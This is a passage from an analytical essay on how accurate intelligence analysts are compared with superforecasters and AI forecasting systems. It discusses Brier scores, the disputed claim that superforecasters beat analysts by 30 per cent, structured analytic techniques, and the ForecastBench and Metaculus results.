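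Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the prediction market and to analysts working conventionally, with some analysts stating probabilities in the official vocabulary and others in numbers. This experiment would resolve most of the uncertainty about how their accuracy compares, and the same design would work for testing a language model.

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

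Much of the pessimism about expert forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of academics, commentators and other political experts. The experts did better than undergraduates, but they were overconfident, experience did not help them, and the better statistical models easily beat even the best of them. According to Mandel and Barnes, the forecasts of Tetlock's best experts explained about 20 per cent of the variance in outcomes, while the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76 per cent.

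The analysts and Tetlock's experts faced different questions and conditions, so it would be rash to conclude that the analysts were almost four times as good. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a commentary on the Canadian results, points out that the experts did worst on long-range questions, often five years ahead or more, whereas 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. Tetlock had also promised his experts anonymity, while the analysts answered to managers.

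Forecasting tournaments are a closer comparison. From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US agencies, ran a four-year contest in which teams from universities and companies forecast events such as leadership changes and oil prices. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2 per cent each year "superforecasters". According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best methods for combining volunteers' answers were on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers report that, over similar time spans, the project's best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts.

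This result reflects well on the analysts, although the two groups answered different questions. It is also hard to reconcile with the tournament's best-known claim.

### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30 per cent

People often say that superforecasters using only public information were 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. The claim seems to have first appeared in print in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. He attributed this to an unnamed participant in the forecasting project and gave no data.

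In a later study, the one people usually cite, Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence community's prediction market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market. Mellers, Baker and colleagues cited this study in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) when they stated that superforecasters had outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30 per cent. Tetlock and Mandel both co-wrote the 2017 paper, so by then the claim had credible support.

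But Goldstein's study did not test superforecasters separately. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler are senior staff at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They acknowledge in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the winning method pooled regular forecasters with superforecasters, and that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also note that fewer than 20 per cent of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he can't have been reporting the final result. He may have seen figures from the previous year, but this doesn't seem to be publicly known.

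The statistical method used to combine forecasts also explains part of the gap. The winning method took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to those with a good record or a promising psychological profile. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. The analysts' market used none of these adjustments. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (two forum users and a research consultancy), found that the volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market when they also used a prediction market, and that a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The review had also originally attributed the win to superforecasters, but the reviewers corrected this after a reader objected.

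Goldstein and his colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results, which would normally make it look better than it is, but several of the project's other methods came within 2 per cent of it.

The market's traders may also have lacked expertise in the questions they answered. One commenter on the review suggested that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble. Access to secret files wouldn't have helped such a trader much, and there is no record of how often traders consulted them.

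The evidence supports the narrower claim that forecasts from a large pool of volunteers, combined using clever statistics, beat a classified prediction market on 139 questions. This impressive result is a good reason for agencies to improve how they combine forecasts. It tells us little about how amateurs compare with the analysts who write intelligence reports, because Goldstein's study didn't score any reports.

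### What the scores leave out

These figures cover only the forecasts that researchers could score. They leave out vague forecasts, and analysts may be vaguest where they know least. When Mandel and Barnes included forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and scored those outcomes as partly true, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. When they instead included forecasts without numerical probabilities and treated each as a 50 per cent forecast, it rose to 0.097. In the larger sample, they treated all 1,609 uncodable forecasts as 50 per cent forecasts, and the full set still did much better than several guessing strategies.

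These checks are reassuring but somewhat lenient, because a 50 per cent forecast can't score worse than 0.25. An official who read "might" as "probably" would have been further off than that if the event didn't happen.

The questions may also have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers observe that more than half of the Canadian forecasts in the 2014 study had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were nearly certain and right. Experts classed 55 per cent of the forecasts as "harder", but they did so after the events, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain the outcomes had looked.

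The high base-rate score of 0.240 means that the outcomes split roughly 60 to 40, but it doesn't show that the questions were difficult. Analysts can phrase an easy forecast positively or negatively. "The president will stay in office" and "the army will not attack" are both forecasts of no change, so a report that mixes positive and negative statements can have an even split of outcomes even if every question is easy. A better test would be whether the analysts beat someone who always predicts no change.

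In Mandel and Barnes's larger sample, the key judgments, which analysts put at the front of a report because they matter most, were as accurate as the rest. Near-certain forecasts, which should be the easiest, discriminated less well than the others between events that happened and events that didn't. Both findings count against the idea that the analysts did well because their questions were easy, but they don't show how the analysts would do on the questions Tetlock gave his experts.

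An average score also reveals very little about how well analysts forecast rare disasters. If the Canadian unit had made one more forecast, giving a war no chance, and the war had then broken out, that forecast would have scored 1, the worst possible, but the unit's average would have risen only from 0.074 to about 0.075. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with an analyst who is wrong only once, about World War III. Brier scores also count a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly any government would.

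People outside the agencies tend to judge analysts only by their worst failures. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, many scholars and officials think the US agencies' poor reputation rests on a handful of cases, such as the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons. A list of famous failures can't give an error rate because it leaves out the forecasts that were right.

Better records would help with most of these problems, but Mandel and Irwin report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. The US prediction market produced a running score, but Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies made negligible use of it in their reporting. Britain is a partial exception. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes an internal website where civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff make anonymous forecasts and track their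 accuracy.

Analysts' memories of their forecasts are a poor substitute for written records. Lehner and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that experts later misremembered their own probabilities by 10 to 15 per cent in the direction of what had happened. An analyst who gave an event a 60 per cent chance may, after it happens, sincerely recall having said 70.

### Which baseline to use

Stastny and Lehner collected calibration figures from several of these studies. Taking the square root of each gives the typical gap between what forecasters said and what happened:

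| Forecasts | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence reports (2014 study) | 13 points |
| Unclassified reports, scored by MITRE's method | 13 points |
| Tetlock's political experts | 16 points |
| US intelligence prediction market | 22 points |
| US intelligence reports, as five readers understood them | 31 points |

The best and worst figures both come from professional intelligence reports. Some of the difference must come from the questions and methods, but nobody can say how much, because only the US market and the US reports covered the same events. No single number describes how accurate analysts are, and the record doesn't show that they are generally poor forecasters. The one government unit that made its own numerical forecasts did very well, and the worst result depends on readers who disagreed about what the reports meant.

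Premise 2 therefore supports the case for models less than it first appears to. The argument is most persuasive if analysts are often wrong, but where researchers have measured them most directly, they were wrong 6 per cent of the time. A model that was wrong about 10 per cent of the same forecasts would do worse than the analysts. For US reports, the analysts' error rate may be much higher, or may only look higher because of the way researchers measured it. All of these studies scored forecasts, so they don't measure how often analysts make other kinds of error, such as misreading a ship's manifest.

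## How consistent and how biased analysts are

Forecasts are only part of what analysts write, and nobody can check most of the rest against the truth. Researchers can still check it for consistency, by testing whether two analysts judge the same case the same way, whether one analyst judges it the same way at different times, and whether the probabilities an analyst states can all be right. They can also look for bias by changing something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a question, and seeing whether the answers change.

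### Disagreement between analysts

Stastny and Lehner's five readers often inferred very different probabilities from the same report, probably in part because it expressed probability in words. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues conclude that intelligence agencies' reliance on such words is ineffective, and recommend exploring the use of numbers wherever feasible.

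Grades for sources have a similar weakness. NATO forces commonly grade a source's reliability from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge it. They grade the information separately, on a scale of 1 to 6. B means "usually reliable" and C means "fairly reliable", but the scale doesn't define how often a source with either grade must be right. Two officers who agree about an informant's record can therefore give the informant different letters. An agency could measure how often this happens by having several officers grade the same informants from the same records.

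ODNI's evaluators use a rubric that turns the Directive 203 standards into grades from poor to excellent. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) tested how far people agree about the quality of a whole report. They gave a simplified version of the rubric to 41 postgraduate students in London, who scored 27 reports on invented intelligence problems. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than between raters. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent.

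When three students scored each report, agreement was only 0.294. Agreement was 0.612 in a new group of 36 students, who first practised on a sample report for 45 minutes in twos and threes. This suggests that training helps a lot, but the second figure comes from only ten reports and its confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, then ran a larger test. Fifteen humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays trained together for two hours, and each scored the same 64 reports over four days. Agreement was 0.366 for a single rater, 0.608 for the average of three raters and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. A standard formula predicts gains of about this size. If single raters have agreement $r$, the average of $k$ raters has agreement

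$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.366$, this gives agreement of 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. It takes six raters to pass 0.75. Dropping the criterion on charts and other visual material raised agreement among three raters to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would.

The raters also complained that the rubric rewarded box-ticking, for example by giving marks for headings that separated evidence from assumptions even when the separation was poor. The grades for the criterion "makes accurate judgments and assessments" describe whether a judgment is unclear, conditional or unconditional, so a clear and confident report could score well on accuracy even if its judgments were wrong.

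These raters were students, and ODNI's evaluators have more training. According to Marcoci and colleagues, two ODNI evaluators score each product independently and discuss their scores, and a third checks the result. ODNI's final scores are therefore probably more consistent than a single student's. But if an agency had one person grade an analyst's report and another grade a model's, it could easily mistake a difference between the graders for a difference between the reports. The agency would do better to have the same three or more people grade both reports without knowing which one the model wrote.

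### Inconsistency within one analyst

Researchers can test whether analysts agree with themselves by giving them the same file twice, a few months apart and with the names changed. The equivalent test is easy to run on a model, but published tests of this kind on intelligence analysts are hard to find, which makes it difficult to compare the two.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, used a weaker test, consistency within a single exercise. Of 25 UK analysts who had just learnt a rule for scoring evidence, 24 applied it inconsistently. Most analysts without this training made up their own rules, and five of the nine whose consistency the researchers could check were also inconsistent.

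Analysts can even contradict themselves in a single answer. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of an analyst who assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so we can tell that at least one is too high without knowing which hypothesis is true.

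Both papers report the same experiment with 50 analysts from a UK intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The analysts read about a man from an invented region with four tribes. They learnt each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 attributes were in each tribe, and which of those attributes the man had. For example, 10 per cent of the Acanda and 90 per cent of the Conda were under 40, and the man was under 40. The analysts then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

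The correct answer comes from Bayes' theorem. For each tribe, one multiplies its share of the population by the share of its members who match the man on each attribute, then scales the four results so that they add up to 100 per cent. (This assumes that the attributes are independent within each tribe.) The third column below shows what the same calculation gives if one leaves out the population shares:

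| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the attributes alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda (hostile) | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango (friendly) | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda (hostile) | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo (friendly) | 45% | 15% | 31% |

Anyone who ignores the population shares will therefore pick the Acanda, which is actually the least likely tribe.

Half of the analysts could use any method they liked, and their four probabilities added up to 154 per cent on average. The other half used an official technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, and their probabilities added up to 177 per cent. When the analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, the totals were 98 and 95 per cent. So they seem to have known that probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but lost track of this when there were four possibilities.

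Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, and other people show it too. In earlier experiments by Mandel, students' estimates of the chance of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism as a whole. A report that lists several ways a war might start could make war look more likely than a report that treats it as one event.

The analysts' answers were also inaccurate. Their probabilities were off by 0.23 on average. Random numbers would have been off by 0.33, so the analysts did better than chance, but they would have done better still by answering 25 per cent for every tribe, which would have given an average error of about 0.135. Only 17 of the 49 analysts who named a most likely tribe chose the right one, compared with about 12 expected from guessing.

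### Framing and confirmation bias

Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, tested whether intelligence agents change their choices when only the wording of a problem changes. They compared agents from a US federal agency with college students and other adults on 30 problems. Medical News Today puts the number of agents at 36, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments* describes them as mostly special agents with an average of seven years at the agency.

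In one problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between saving 200 of them for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another version presents the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody dies, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Every option saves 200 people on average, yet people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

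The agents showed this framing effect more strongly than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults fell in between. Reyna argues that experienced people rely more on the gist ("some people are saved" versus "perhaps nobody is saved") and less on the arithmetic. She had predicted the result from this theory, and a change to the experiment designed to test it made the students look as biased as the agents.

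This is good evidence that experience in intelligence work does not protect people against framing. It is weaker evidence about analysts, because special agents mostly investigate cases, and in these problems they were choosing policies, which analysts usually leave to officials. It also doesn't provide an error rate, because neither option is wrong and the only mistake is switching between them when the wording changes. The finding may matter most for the officials who read the reports, if they respond to wording in the same way.

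Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. It is a popular explanation for the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, but there is only weak experimental evidence that analysts are especially prone to it. Lehner and Adelman, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, note that most research on the bias uses abstract tasks with few items of evidence. They gave 24 people a more complex task, and participants with experience of analysis showed less bias at the outset than those without.

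The British experiment also found little sign of confirmation bias. All 25 analysts who could choose their own method considered all four tribes. Of the 20 whose reasoning the researchers could classify, 16 weighed evidence both for and against each tribe, and the other four counted only the evidence in favour. However, the task gave the analysts no reason to prefer one tribe at the start, so the result may not hold for an analyst who has told ministers for years that a regime is stable.

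Martha Whitesmith's chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* combines the results of earlier experiments on confirmation bias and serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes the conclusion. It finds no compelling evidence that either affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. She thinks serial position effects probably depend on working conditions, such as how much information people have to absorb, whether they must rely on memory and whether they have to answer for their conclusions. If so, an agency could reduce these effects by changing the conditions, and a measurement of bias from one office may not apply to another.

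### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Agencies have tried to reduce such biases with structured techniques, and the analysis of competing hypotheses is among the best known. Its inventor, Richards Heuer, described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, which should exclude one another and preferably cover every possibility.
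2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working along each row, score how well the item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative scores for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely, and the one with the most is the first to reject.
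6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future events that would support or undermine them.

The fifth step is the strangest, because it ignores all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an army is preparing an attack or a routine exercise. The scores below follow an example from Mandel and colleagues:

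| Evidence | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Troops have moved to the border | 2 | 0 |
| Field hospitals have opened | 2 | 0 |
| The army has stockpiled fuel | 2 | 1 |
| The army has cancelled all leave | 2 | 0 |
| Some reservists have gone home | −2 | −1 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−2** | **−1** |

The technique favours the exercise hypothesis, even though four of the five items strongly suggest an attack. Mandel and his co-authors suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. A claim about what one army is doing is not universal, so a single inconsistent fact seldom refutes it in the way that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

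The technique can also turn small differences between analysts into opposite conclusions. For example, three analysts might agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A (−1 each, for a total of −5) and that three items count more strongly against B, but differ in how readily they give a −2. The first rates all three items against B −2, so B totals −6 and A looks more likely. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, so the hypotheses tie at −5. The third rates all three −1, so B totals −3 and looks more likely.

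In the British experiment, the technique did not help. The 25 analysts who used it, just after half a day's training, had an average error of 0.26, against 0.21 for the 25 who did not, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups ranked the tribes about equally poorly, and 9 of the 25 analysts who used the technique picked the right one, compared with 8 of 24 in the other group. Dhami and colleagues found that only 3 of the analysts using the technique took the population shares into account, against 13 of the others, probably because none of its eight steps mentions base rates.

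The technique's one benefit was that analysts who used it were much better at recognising which attributes were informative. Their ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the others. But the analysts with better ratings were no more accurate, perhaps because adding up negative scores is a poor way to use what they had learnt.

Defenders of the technique could fairly object to this test. Only 5 of the 25 followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 counted evidence both for and against. Heuer also designed the technique to make analysts consider possibilities they would otherwise overlook, but the exercise named all four tribes for them. Mandel and his co-authors argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. This seems right about the scoring rule, but much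 less so about listing hypotheses, which matters most when analysts aren't given the list.

Other tests are not encouraging. In Whitesmith's own experiment, which used an intelligence scenario, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial position effects. Lehner and Adelman found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people without experience of analysis. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants judged a criminal case and showed no bias with or without the technique, which they failed to apply properly. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock criticize agencies for adopting such methods on the word of respected insiders, without testing them systematically.

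Official training in both Britain and the United States includes the technique, so an agency might reject a model for not following its eight steps, even though there is little evidence that following them makes people more accurate.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues got much better answers from the same 50 analysts without retraining anyone. They first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 1. If the original probabilities add up to $S$, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each:

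$$p_i' = p_i - \frac{S-1}{4}$$

The earlier example of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 becomes 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. This correction reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35 per cent. Dividing each probability by the total reduced the error slightly more, to 0.13. When the researchers averaged all 50 analysts' answers after the first correction, the error fell to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original.

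These gains are less impressive than they sound, because averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. The average of many corrected random answers is close to 25 per cent for each tribe, which alone gives an error of about 0.135. Only the further fall to 0.09 shows that the analysts knew something, and someone who ignored all 12 attributes and repeated the population shares would have done almost as well, with an error of 0.095. But averaging the analysts' answers did make their ranking of the tribes steadily more accurate, which averaging random answers did not, and the population shares alone put the wrong tribe first.

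Most of the reduction in error came from averaging the judgments of just two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent did not help. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the analysts share.

An agency could therefore have three analysts estimate a probability separately, correct the totals and take the average. This would take more of their time, but it is an available method, so a model should be compared with it as well as with a single analyst. An agency can also correct a model's probabilities in the same way, and a comparison that corrected only one side would be unfair.

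### From exercises to finished reports

All of these experiments used artificial tasks. The analysts in the British study worked alone on an unfamiliar puzzle full of exact percentages, and most of them were new to the job. They also didn't have to judge whether the source in the puzzle was lying, because he had been given a truth serum. In real work, an analyst usually knows the country, can ask colleagues and has to judge whether sources are lying. Real reports also go to other specialists and a manager before publication.

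Mandel and his co-authors expect analysts to be even less coherent at work, where it is harder to see how their judgments relate. The official vocabulary can hide the problem. "Likely" means at least 55 per cent, so a report that calls each of two rival explanations "likely" must be wrong about at least one of them. A reviewer would probably notice this in a single paragraph, but perhaps not across two reports written months apart.

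The Canadian forecasts had been through review and were very accurate, but they provide little evidence of how well analysts divide probability among four or five rival explanations, as they must when they ask who carried out an attack or what a ship is carrying. Most of the forecasts seem to have been about whether one particular thing would happen, and the British analysts' totals were also close to 100 per cent when they had only two possibilities to consider.

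Review probably removes some kinds of error better than others. A manager can check that four probabilities add up correctly, but is less likely to notice a framing effect if the wording affects managers in the same way. An agency could measure the effect of review by keeping every draft and comparing its probabilities with those in the finished report.

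## How models score on the same measures

Premise 3 requires someone to have measured a model's error rate on the analysts' own task and found it no higher than theirs. Most published comparisons of models with people involve forecasting, and by late 2026 the best AI systems were scoring about as well as very good human forecasters. How far this supports the premise depends on who those forecasters were, what they had to forecast and how many questions they answered.

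### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should answer the same questions from the same information. An agency could easily give its analysts secret files that the model cannot search, or give the model thousands of documents that no analyst has time to read. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) avoids both problems with a tournament in which people and models used identical information to forecast how well business ventures would do. They all submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

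A model trained on text written after an event may remember what happened. Researchers who need quick results often test models on past events that happened after the training data ended, but a model with a search engine may still find the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast, on two sets of questions that had already resolved. Its developers found that 1.65 per cent of its search results leaked later information. Even that rate could matter, because the system's lead was only 0.003. If leaks occur at random and the system reads 20 results per question, it will meet at least one leak on about 28 per cent of the questions.

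Models and humans should get the same statistical adjustments. In another case from the review, a model beat a human crowd only after the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities, and they did not rescale the crowd's. A similar adjustment made the Canadian analysts much better calibrated, so rescaling only one side could easily decide the result.

The people in a human baseline need relevant qualifications and a reason to try. Students earning a flat fee would be a poor substitute for analysts who know a country well and have to defend their answers to a manager. Participants also need a realistic amount of time. A model may answer in minutes, but an agency would learn little about what its analysts produce in a week by limiting them to the same few minutes.

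*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should report about their human baselines. They should state how many people took part, what qualifications those people had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer some other reference point. An intelligence agency could use most of this list unchanged.

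### Base rates and sample sizes

Suppose a model forecasts coups with a Brier score of 0.07, and analysts forecast close elections with a score of 0.15. The model looks twice as good, but coups are rare and close elections are not:

| | Brier score | Base rate | Score from always stating the base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (coups) | 0.07 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Analysts (elections) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 |

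The analysts improved on the base rate by much more than the model did. Even skill scores don't make the comparison entirely fair, because some kinds of event are harder to predict than others even when their base rates are the same. A fair comparison requires giving the analysts and the model the same questions.

Developers' claims can be hard to interpret because the meaning of a score depends on how often the forecast events happened. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that a military planning system correctly answered 73 per cent of yes-or-no geopolitical questions 12 months ahead, compared with an "expert baseline" of 68 per cent. If three quarters of the events never happened, someone who always answered "no" would have beaten both. The paper gives the system's Brier score as 0.18 and treats 0.25 as the threshold for good calibration, but a forecaster can score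 0.25 by answering 50 per cent every time. A Brier score of 0.18 represents a skill of 0.28 if half of the events happened, but only 0.04 if a quarter did.

A comparison also needs enough cases. To tell two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

cases. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5 per cent test, which reports a difference that isn't there one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is there. Telling an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 4 per cent then takes about 6,700 cases per group. The gap between 73 and 68 per cent takes about 1,300. Larger differences need fewer cases, so an agency could tell the Canadian analysts' 6 per cent from a model's 10 per cent with about 720 forecasts each.

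Testing the analysts and the model on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because cases that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. If the analysts are wrong on 5 per cent of cases, the model is wrong on 4 per cent, and 3 per cent are cases that both get wrong, about 2,350 shared cases are enough. If their errors are unrelated, using the same cases gives no such reduction.

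Researchers with too few cases often find no significant difference and then describe the two groups as equal. With 200 cases per group, a test would fail about half the time to detect that a model makes twice as many errors as the analysts (10 per cent against 5). Premise 3 needs evidence that the model is no worse than the analysts, which is harder to get. If both error rates are really 5 per cent, it takes about 7,500 cases per group to show with the same confidence that the model's error rate is less than one percentage point higher than the analysts'.

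### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems on questions about future events. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict, while market questions come from prediction platforms. In 2024, the institute also asked superforecasters to answer some of the questions.

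AI systems have improved quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' score on market questions at roughly 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059, and described this as an error rate about 50 per cent larger. However, a Brier score is a mean squared error, not an error rate. Its square root gives a typical distance between forecast and outcome of about 20 percentage points for the superforecasters and 24 for the AI system.

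By July 2026 several systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final answer. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters overall gave a p-value of 0.41, while systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are compatible with equal accuracy but do not show it. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

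Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even that. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the human baseline is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their views. Their score comes from that one occasion, while the AI systems have kept improving since.

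The baseline also doesn't meet the requirement that humans and models answer the same questions. An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, acknowledges that the original superforecasters and the newest models had no questions in common. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but says the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

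The test also favours the humans by comparing one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. A reader raised this objection to the Forecasting Research Institute's GPT-4.5 results. It applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

Market questions are also a weak test because the systems can see the market's current price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices in August. Of 527 forecasters, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. (Without such a correction, 527 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about 26 winners by luck alone.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters'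 median came closest to reliably beating the price. Intelligence agencies usually have no such price to consult on questions like whether a foreign general will lose his job.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market indicators. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The sample is small because the central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year.

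### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison. Ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. In the spring 2026 contest, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and the Pros on 99 of them. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the Pros since 2024. Zero means equal accuracy, and negative scores mean that the Pros did better:

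| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests but not in either of the last two. For the summer contest the p-value was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the bots could be about that far behind the Pros or ahead of them. This doesn't show who is better, but it is good evidence that the large gap of early 2025 has closed.

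Results for individual bots were worse. The four best individual forecasters of the summer were all Pros, as were six of the top ten, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that ordinary models, used without forecasting software, were close to the average of Metaculus's users but far from the Pros. In November, the same blog estimated that ordinary models were about six months behind the specialised systems. A general-purpose chatbot given to an agency's analysts is therefore unlikely to forecast as well as the bots at the top of the table.

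On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours, using a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

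The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best available. In the summer contest against the Pros, no bot finished above the fourth-placed human, which suggests that the Cup result partly reflects who entered. The scoring also rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which presumably helps a program that can check the news at all hours. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such results "exhibition results" but concedes that the systems are now close to human performance. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

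The same forecaster describes an AI agent that read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board to answer one question. He thinks such agents can do a week of his research in half an hour. This work is much closer to an analyst's job than guessing Tesla's deliveries. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the two are about equally accurate, an agency could afford to ask the AI far more questions.

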